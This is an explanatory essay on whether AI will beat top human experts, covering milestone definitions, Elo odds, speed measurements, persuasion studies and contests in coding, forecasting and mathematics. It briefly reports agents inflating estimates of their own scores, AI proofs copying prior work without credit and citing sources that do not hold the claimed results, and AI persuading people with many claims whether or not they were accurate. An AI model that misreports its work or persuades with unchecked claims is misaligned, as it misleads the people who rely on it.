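# Will AI outperform the best human experts at most tasks?

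## What would it mean for AI to beat the best experts at most tasks?

AI programs have beaten the strongest human players at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since 2016. Some researchers and forecasters now expect the same across most intellectual work. The strong form of this claim is that AI will become very likely to beat the best human experts on nearly all tasks, above all in speed. Governments plan for something close to this. For example, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a trajectory in which "AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

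The claim that AI beats the best experts at most tasks is ambiguous in four ways. "Beats" could mean that AI's work is better, more reliable, faster or cheaper. "The best experts" could mean the few best people in the world or merely very good professionals. "Most tasks" depends on which tasks are counted and how much weight each gets. The claim also leaves open the conditions of the comparison, including how much time and money each side gets, which tools each can use, and whether the human can use AI too. Two people who interpret the claim differently can agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether AI has overtaken the experts.

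### Tasks, agents and benchmarks

A task is a piece of work with a starting point and a way to judge the result. Economists often take tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor catalogue of the work people do in each occupation. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the paper projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

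Those numbers are projections of how often AI will produce work of "minimally sufficient quality", meaning work that would just about do. A top expert should also meet that standard nearly every time, so the projections are only weak evidence about whether AI would outperform one.

The comparison also needs to specify which AI system is being tested. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent that can carry out tasks with many steps by running it in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next command. The same model can do much better or worse depending on its tools and budget, so a result reflects the whole system rather than the model alone.

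A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Many benchmarks include a human baseline, which is the measured time or score of people who attempted the same tasks. OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped to build, covers realistic job tasks from across the US economy. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval shortly after the benchmark's release, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, but the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI attributes this mismatch to the benchmark not fully reflecting the work, though slow adoption could also explain some of it. Parity with industry experts is a lower bar than beating the best experts, because it means winning about half the time against people who are usually not among the best few in the world.

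*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has rapidly and broadly passed documented expert baselines on tasks that are "bounded, well-specified, evaluable". Benchmark tasks almost have to fit this description, because it is hard to score a task whose goal is vague or whose result takes years to judge. Much of the work people pay top experts to do is hard to score for the same reasons.

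### Heavy favourites and the Elo scale

A reasonable convention is to call a competitor a "heavy favourite" if it has at least a 90% chance of winning. The exact figure is arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary because "better than" covers everything from a slight edge to near-certain victory.

Chess has a standard way of turning such chances into a distance. The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

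P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Rearranging gives the odds, P/(1 − P) = 10^(d/400). Odds of 9 to 1, or P = 90%, require a lead of d = 400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 382 points. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 800 points gives about 99%.

P counts a draw as half a win, so a player who wins 80 games in 100 and draws the other 20 also scores 0.9. This matters little in Go, where draws are rare, but it matters for expert work. Two doctors who both reach the right diagnosis, for example, have drawn. On tasks where experts already get the answer right, even an extremely capable AI may not win often.

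Elo also shows how much depends on the choice of opponent. Suppose an AI system stands 382 points above a competent professional, and a top expert stands 300 points above that same professional. The AI is a heavy favourite against the professional. Its lead over the top expert is 82 points, or about a 62% chance. (This assumes that rating gaps add up neatly, which they may not do outside games.)

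An AI with a higher average score than an expert can still often lose to that expert, because scores vary around the average. Suppose an AI averages 75 out of 100 on some kind of task and an expert averages 70, and their scores vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about 14, much larger than the AI's 5-point average lead, so the AI wins only about 64% of the time. It would need an average lead of about 18 points to win 90% of the time.

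An AI can also win most contests against an expert while scoring lower on average. If it scores 80 nine times in ten and zero the tenth time, it wins 90% of contests against an expert who always scores 75, but its average is only 72. Whether anyone should call that AI better depends on how much harm a zero does. A failed draft of a press release does little harm, while a wrong drug dose could kill someone.

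The 90% is also ambiguous, because it could apply to a task drawn at random or to each kind of task separately. An AI that always wins on nine kinds of task and always loses on the tenth has a 90% chance on a task drawn at random, but nobody would want it for the tenth kind. The most natural reading of "nearly all tasks" is that the AI has at least a 90% chance on nearly every kind of task.

### The definitions in use

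Forecasters have proposed several milestones that sound like "AI beats the best experts". The closest match is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a term from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", so an AI that only matches the experts would qualify, despite the word "dominating".

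To make the milestone testable, the AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It only has to automate 10% of those jobs at a time, but it must be able to do so for any 10%, using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

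This test seems weaker than the definition because most people in remote jobs are not top experts, so an AI could replace nearly all of them and still be worse than the best mathematicians or chip designers. It is still harder than any benchmark, since a job includes all the ill-defined parts that benchmark designers leave out. Other writers use the term more loosely. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, Zvi describes TED-AI as AI that can "do all digital tasks", without mentioning how well the best humans do them.

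The AI Futures Project reserves "superintelligence" for a much larger lead, in which the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group measures these gaps in standard deviations, so if the best human is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it. A heavy favourite presumably falls between TED-AI and superintelligence.

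The group has a narrower milestone for AI research alone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts it for 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top researchers now use AI every day, so an AI that beats them when they work without it might not add much to a team that already has AI help.

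Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar term, but its definition varies the most. Roughly, it means AI that can do almost any mental task people can do. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying which humans. The top level of Google DeepMind's AGI scale, which METR also describes, is "Superhuman", where the system outperforms 100% of skilled humans.

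The most exact version comes from a survey question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, judged against 2025 performance, and at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. (Neither 90 is a chance of winning: one picks out the opponent and the other is a share of tasks.)

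A footnote to the same publication describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a different standard from the 90th percentile, because in a profession of 100,000 people, 10,000 rank above the 90th percentile, and the top expert may be far ahead of most of them. The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so a forecast on this question is partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

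AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, includes this definition and reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

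This definition is the most demanding about tasks, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. But it doesn't specify whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones. An older definition with the same name does specify the level of human performance. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces it to Müller and Bostrom, who asked about machines that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human".

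| Milestone | Source | Human comparator | Tasks | Cost or resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | Top human experts; equalling them is enough | Virtually all cognitive tasks; the test uses 95% of US remote jobs | No price limit; a cap on computing power |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the human cost |
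| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | "Human workers", level unstated | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than the human |

The wording of the question can change forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In the round that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024, the date by which respondents saw an even chance was 56 years later for occupations than for tasks, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The gap is surprising because doing every task would seem to imply doing every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and say they do not know why. One possible explanation is the order of questions. People in the occupations group first had to think about truck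 drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and thinking about a whole job may bring to mind difficulties that the word "task" does not.

### One software fault under different rules

In a hypothetical case, a payment server occasionally loses a transaction. An engineer who has maintained the code for years can usually find and fix the fault in 40 minutes, and never in less than 20. At $150 an hour, the repair costs about $100. An AI agent produces a patch in 6 minutes for $4.

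Suppose first that the winner is whoever submits the earliest patch that passes the project's automatic tests. The agent submits its patch while the engineer is still reading the logs, so it wins whenever the patch passes, which is 95% of the time.

Now suppose that a patch succeeds only if it survives a month of real use without further repair, and that speed doesn't matter. The engineer succeeds 97% of the time and the agent 80%, because some of the agent's patches pass the tests but break something the tests don't cover. If their failures are independent, the agent wins about 2% of contests, the engineer wins 19%, and the rest are draws. Counting each draw as half a win, the agent scores about 0.42, which puts it roughly 60 Elo points behind.

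The result also depends on who the agent is compared with. A skilled contractor on their first day with the code might need half a day to find the fault, and their patches might survive 75 times in 100. The agent is far faster than this contractor, and its patches are very slightly more likely to survive.

The owners could also spend more by having the agent make 100 attempts and select the most promising patch. Suppose the selected patches survive 99 times in 100. The agent would then slightly beat the maintainer on durability, but it would cost $400 to the maintainer's $100. On this one task, that would satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit but not Grace and colleagues' requirement that the machine be cheaper.

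## When AI can do a task, is it faster than the best expert?

The agent in the payment-server example wrote its patch in 6 minutes, while the engineer took 40, and 95% of the agent's patches passed the tests. Speed given success is how fast the agent is when it completes the task. Its chance of finishing first also depends on how often it succeeds. An agent that needs a tenth of the expert's time but succeeds on one attempt in five will lose a one-attempt race to a reliable expert 80% of the time.

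Claims that AI is faster are usually about speed given success. METR writes, "When AIs solve tasks they’re usually much faster than humans." A list of answers to common questions in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a little more specific: agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, though this varies with the model, the task and the setup. (A time horizon is easy to mistake for a running time. A horizon of five hours means that a system has an even chance on work that takes a person five hours. The system itself may need far less.)

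### Measured times

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed people and agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about eight and a half times as fast. The people charged about $25 per task on average, so probably few of them were top experts.

People were more than twice as fast as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at everyday errands in a web browser. In *ClawBench* (2026), which has 153 such tasks, people took a median of 266 seconds. Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 593 seconds, and about 700 on the runs where it succeeded.

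*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides more recent running times for three agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, with no time limit. The median run lasted 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The study did not time people on these tasks, but a preliminary round collected models' guesses about how their speed would compare with a skilled professional's. The professional would take about four times as long as the model according to Fable 5's guesses, and about three times as long according to Sol's. Both models' guesses showed no speed advantage on short tasks and a roughly tenfold advantage on long ones. These guesses deserve little weight, since Sol's forecasts of its own running time in the main study were typically about three times too long.

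Timing only the successful runs probably makes AI look faster than its users find it, because the tasks it completes tend to be the easier ones. *BIABench* (2026) tested agents on analyzing biological images. Runs that scored at least 0.5 took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for runs that scored below 0.1. Within any one task, slow runs scored about as well as fast ones, so the gap probably arises because agents take longer and fail more often on hard tasks.

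Another limitation is that METR timed skilled professionals rather than the best experts. It notes that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster. If an agent is five times as fast as a skilled professional, and a top engineer is twice as fast as that professional, the agent is only two and a half times as fast as the top engineer.

### Where the speed comes from

Much of AI's speed advantage comes from how fast it reads and writes. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, Fable 5.1 produced about 80 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second. That is dozens of words a second, compared with one or two for a fast typist. Much of this text is the model's reasoning, so the finished work appears more slowly than this.

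Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that comparing the hardware speeds of chips and brains is misleading. Synapses fire up to about 100 times a second, while an AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, and some people infer a far larger speed advantage for AI from this difference. But a chip goes through a huge number of ticks to produce a single token. Computers multiply large numbers billions of times faster than people do but write prose only tens of times faster, so no single multiple describes how fast AI "thinks".

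AI could also write faster than it does today. The online note *llms can be faster* points out that no law of nature requires a human-level AI to think at a human pace, and that specialised chips can already generate text much faster than ordinary chatbots do. AI could therefore become far faster than top experts without becoming any smarter than them.

Agents also don't need to sleep. A person who starts a 40-hour job at 9am on Monday finishes at 5pm on Friday. An agent that worked at the same pace without stopping would finish at 1am on Wednesday.

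A user can run many copies of an agent at once. Fifty copies can read 500 contracts in about the time one copy takes to read ten. Extra copies help much less with a mathematical proof in which each step depends on the previous one.

### What takes the speed away

An agent's writing speed doesn't help while it waits for something else to finish. *AIM* (2026), a study of automated research, allowed up to 6 hours for each system optimisation task and up to 24 hours for each model development task. In some of the tasks used by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, an agent writes code to reproduce a research paper's results. They limited each reproduction to four hours on a powerful chip, and 6 of the 19 they graded reached that limit.

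Suppose an expert's 8-hour task consists of 6 hours of thinking and typing and 2 hours of waiting for experiments. An agent that thinks and types 20 times as fast would do the first part in 18 minutes but still wait 2 hours, so it would be about 3.5 times as fast overall. Even if thinking and typing took no time, the agent would be only four times as fast. If a person spends an hour checking the result, the agent with the 20-fold speedup is about 2.4 times as fast overall.

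Speed comparisons often leave out the time people spend checking the AI's work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* warns that people may still need to verify what agents produce. METR similarly says that measuring how much AI speeds up research requires counting the time people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output.

Agents also lose time when they have to operate a screen. In *ClawBench*, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 61 browser actions per task, or roughly one every ten seconds. People can take in a page at a glance and click. METR reports that time horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, and 44% were hard for them. An expert would probably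 still be faster at a job that consists mostly of clicking through an unfamiliar program.

### Is AI faster by definition?

Participants in the discussion of Erdil's post also considered a broader claim, that whenever AI has been able to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than humans. One participant objected that this is a tautology, because people only say that AI can do a task once it beats the best humans at it. In 1997, a chess program on an ordinary PC could perhaps have matched the top players if it had orders of magnitude more thinking time than they did. But people said that AI had mastered chess only when IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on a supercomputer, beat Garry Kasparov at normal speed.

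The reply was that the claim could have turned out false. Extra time might not have been enough for the program, since a PC of that era would also have run out of memory. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, extra time seems to have helped people more than programs. People studied the most promising lines deeply, while programs spent much of their time on bad moves. The reply also excluded unlimited time and hardware, because otherwise AI would count as superhuman at chess as soon as someone wrote down a procedure for searching through the moves.

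The point about correspondence chess doesn't fully answer the objection, which was about a program with far more time than its opponent. In correspondence chess, both sides get more time.

A better way to avoid the tautology is to define success without reference to human performance. *ClawBench* counts a run as a success if it completes the task, regardless of how long a person would take. Sonnet 4.6 could do some of the tasks but was still slower than people. So the claim that AI is always faster at tasks it can do is false rather than tautological, though the result is consistent with METR's "usually".

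The objection still explains part of the pattern. When AI needs much longer than experts to match them, people tend to say it can't do the task yet. This stage has often been short because computers and programs improve quickly, so examples of AI that was slow but as good as experts are easy to overlook.

### When retries turn speed into wins

Suppose an expert reliably completes a task in 8 hours, while an AI agent takes half an hour per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. When the agent succeeds, it is 16 times as fast as the expert, but with a single attempt it has only a 20% chance of beating the expert.

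The agent has time for 16 attempts before the expert finishes. If someone can tell immediately whether an attempt has failed, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^16 ≈ 97%

After 11 attempts, which take five and a half hours, the agent has about a 91% chance of having succeeded at least once. If it keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs five attempts on average, or two and a half hours, so its 16-fold speed advantage shrinks to about threefold. The user could also run 16 attempts at once and have a 97% chance of a correct result within half an hour, at 16 times the cost of one attempt.

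If nobody can detect failures, the extra attempts don't help. The user ends up with 16 answers, of which about three are right, and has no way to pick between them. The chance of choosing a right one is still 20%. (If right answers tend to agree and wrong ones differ, the user can do better by taking the most common answer.)

Most real checks are imperfect. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are correct, and a check accepts all of those but also one in ten of the wrong ones. It then accepts 20 correct attempts and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 71% of the time. More attempts can't raise this figure, because they add accepted wrong answers as well as right ones. For accepted answers to be right 90% of the time, the check would have to accept fewer than 3% of the wrong attempts. The automatic judges in programming contests may be that strict, but few checks in ordinary work are.

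Agents can't always check their own attempts reliably. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and then estimate their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores. A human expert could check the attempts instead, but if each check takes half an hour, 16 checks take 8 hours, which is as long as doing the task.

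The 97% also depends on the attempts being independent, and real attempts aren't, because they all use the same model, instructions and tools. If the model lacks a crucial fact or misreads an ambiguous instruction, it will probably do so again on the next attempt. An average success rate of 20% could mean that the agent has a 20% chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest. In the second case, 16 attempts solve no more tasks than one does. If the agent has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others, 16 attempts solve about 50% of all the tasks. Repeated runs therefore usually bring diminishing returns.

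Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's results suggest that an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. They asked each agent to work on the same task for different lengths of time, starting afresh each time. The longest time requested was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same for nearly two-thirds of the tasks and rose for only about a quarter. This is weak evidence about whether attempts are independent, since some of the unchanged scores were successes both times.

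### Persuasion

Speed matters differently in a live conversation, because the faster side can say more before it ends. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in opinion with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to this group, AI shifted opinion by about 13 or 14 points, depending on which studies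 one combines. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
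| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |

The debaters were top experts by most standards. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, and the best performers in their group won up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders across the first two studies was higher than the AI's. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. These estimates are averages over many conversations, so a debater could still do better than the AI in a particular one.

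The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

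The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and response time, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This is good evidence that the AI won mainly by saying more in the time available. We can't tell from the experiment whether speed or length mattered more, because the researchers limited both together.

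The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

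The rules of the chat probably slowed the humans too. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send much more information in 14 minutes and might close some of the gap.

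## How has AI done in direct contests with top experts?

Most studies compare AI with ordinary professionals, but the persuasion experiments included world-champion debaters. A few other studies compare AI with some of the world's best people in programming, forecasting, mathematics or scientific computing. AI has clearly beaten the best people in programming contests and is roughly level with the best forecasters. Its results in mathematics and scientific computing are impressive but harder to interpret, because the people and the AI worked under different rules.

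### Competitive programming

The AtCoder World Tour Finals is an annual contest in Japan for about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers. In its heuristic division, contestants work on a single open-ended problem, and the program with the highest score wins. In its algorithm division, they solve several mathematical problems that each require an efficient way to compute the exact answer.

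In 2025, OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division only. Its models weren't yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The model worked without human help and led for much of the ten-hour contest before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who used to work at OpenAI, overtook it. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that he finished with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The other 11 human finalists finished behind the model.

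AI also did well against the best students that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system ranked sixth against 330 people at the International Olympiad in Informatics, after placing in the 49th percentile a year earlier. At the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, including one that no human team solved. Before the next AtCoder finals, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its agent had beaten 804 people to win one of AtCoder's regular four-hour heuristic contests.

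OpenAI won both divisions of AtCoder's World Tour Finals in July 2026. The heuristic division lasted two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants could resubmit without penalty but had to wait five minutes between submissions and couldn't submit between 10pm and 8am. AtCoder computed the final scores on inputs it hadn't used for the live rankings, so tuning a program to the live rankings helped little.

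The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they expected to favour people, but Dębiak said that OpenAI "completely demolished" the human competitors. He told Understanding AI that people would have needed several more days of work to catch up, but warned that this was a rough and uncertain guess.

The algorithm division had five problems and a seven-hour limit. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. It solved problems A, B and C quickly, apparently in under an hour, but after two hours it had made several failed attempts at both D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. The Decoder quotes Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, as saying that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen.

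Different problems were hard for the AI and for the humans. The AI quickly solved problem C, which no human solved, but took three hours to solve problem D, which at least one human solved.

Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness (the code that runs the model) that let it use more computing power during the contest. It had no internet access. He didn't say how much computing power it used, so the cost of the win is unknown.

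AI is probably a heavy favourite in this kind of contest. The AI scored nearly twice as much as the runner-up in one division, and in the other the previous year's champion thought people would need days to catch up. These margins are stronger evidence than the two wins alone, which don't show that the AI had a 90% chance of winning each division. A system with an even chance in each would win both a quarter of the time.

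### Forecasting

Forecasting contests are harder to interpret because luck affects the results much more. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, runs two contests that compare people with AI. The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions per season, such as who will win an election. FutureEval compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with professional forecasters whom Metaculus picks.

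The two contests seemed to have opposite results in 2026. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. In an earlier Cup that year, people took the top two places and an AI system from Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But in the summer round of FutureEval, the professionals took the top four individual places, and their team of ten led the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question.

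That 0.26-point lead between the teams is tiny. FutureEval's head-to-head score depends on the probability each side gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of this size is like giving the right answer a 50.13% chance when the other side gave it 50%. Metaculus's test of the difference gave p = 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. So the result gives almost no reason to think either team was better.

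The professionals' lead used to be much larger. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* gives these figures for earlier rounds:

| Round | Professionals' lead (points per question) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
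| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |

A 20-point lead is like giving the right answer a 61% probability when the other side gave it 50%. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the professionals answered a subset of them. The professionals' lead of 1.25 points could easily have been due to chance.

An AI can win the Cup even if the best people and the best AI systems are equally good. For example, if 50 equally skilled forecasters entered and ten of them were AI systems, an AI would win one Cup in five on average, and the chance of at least one AI win in four Cups would be 59%. The Cup ranks individual entrants, and the winner is usually both good and lucky. The best AI systems in the Cup may not have entered FutureEval.

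The top four places in FutureEval suggest that the best professionals still had an edge over the best single bot, although luck also affects those rankings. The teams could still be equally good if the bots gained more from having their forecasts combined. Combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors, and it helps most when team members make different mistakes. The other six professionals may also have been no better than the bots.

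Rankings in the Cup also depend heavily on which forecasters are included. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the spring 2026 Cup, it ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the median for that group. Many of the other entrants had made only a few forecasts.

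The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on its benchmark ForecastBench. In summer 2026, it concluded that the best AI systems had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, unlike the new geopolitical problems its clients bring. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy prediction-market prices. In one earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

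Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection about copying market prices is serious. An AI that repeats those prices could match a superforecaster without adding any information, and it would be of little use on questions that have no market. The objection applies to some contests more than others, and the FutureEval results also suggest rough parity. The evidence so far doesn't make AI a heavy favourite over the best forecasters.

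### Research mathematics

First Proof is a project by academic mathematicians that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report the project's first formally graded test, which they ran between 28 May and 1 June 2026. They collected ten problems from mathematicians who had already solved them, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to work on the problems without human input. At least two specialists reviewed each solution without knowing which system had produced it.

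Reviewers considered at least one solution correct or nearly correct for seven of the ten problems. For two others, the best attempt needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last, a metric geometry problem that its author had solved in about two weeks using a third of his working time.

One system solved a problem about random processes by a new route that impressed the reviewers. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it. Three systems solved another problem by adapting an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places almost line by line, and none properly acknowledged how much they had taken from it. Reviewers also found that AI solutions often gave routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

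Nature reported that the models "didn’t live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". This is true in the sense that the mathematicians had solved all ten problems and the AI systems hadn't. But the human score was bound to be perfect, because First Proof only accepted problems that their authors had already solved. The mathematicians also chose their own problems and took as long as they needed, from a few hours to several months. Probably no mathematician alive could solve ten problems from ten different fields in 24 hours.

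The choice of problems also put the AI at a slight disadvantage. Before the test, First Proof tried its problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten. It dropped two other candidate problems because AI showed that they followed quickly from published results.

A third batch followed in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages and a penalty for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that calls several models many times, solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Both results were two higher than in June, when OpenAI's model was GPT-5.5 Pro. With only ten new problems in each batch, some of the improvement could be due to luck or easier problems.

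Every problem in the October batch had a correct solution from at least one system, ignoring citations and writing quality, which were still weak. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in all ten of its solutions.

When an AI and a mathematician both prove a result correctly, they draw unless speed or cost counts, so an AI that gets nine proofs out of ten right doesn't necessarily beat mathematicians 90% of the time. The AI would often win easily on speed. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro worked through nine of the problems one after another in 5.8 hours, for a total of $117.

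### Scientific and research code

In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reported on a test of 100 scientific coding tasks. Each AI system started with a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it. The system could use some data during development, but its final program was scored on hidden test cases. It won a task if that program scored higher than an expert's solution.

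Claude Opus 5.5 won 86 of the 100 tasks, 72 of them by more than five points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 81, GLM-5.3 won 67 and Grok 4.7 won 61. Each system tried each task once. If the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, Opus 5.5's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 91%, so it may or may not meet the 90% convention for a heavy favourite.

More importantly, EconoTimes doesn't say who wrote the expert solutions, how long they spent, or whether they were trying to get the highest possible score. An expert who needs a program for a research project will often stop improving it once it works well enough, and that program is much easier to beat than one the same expert would write for a contest.

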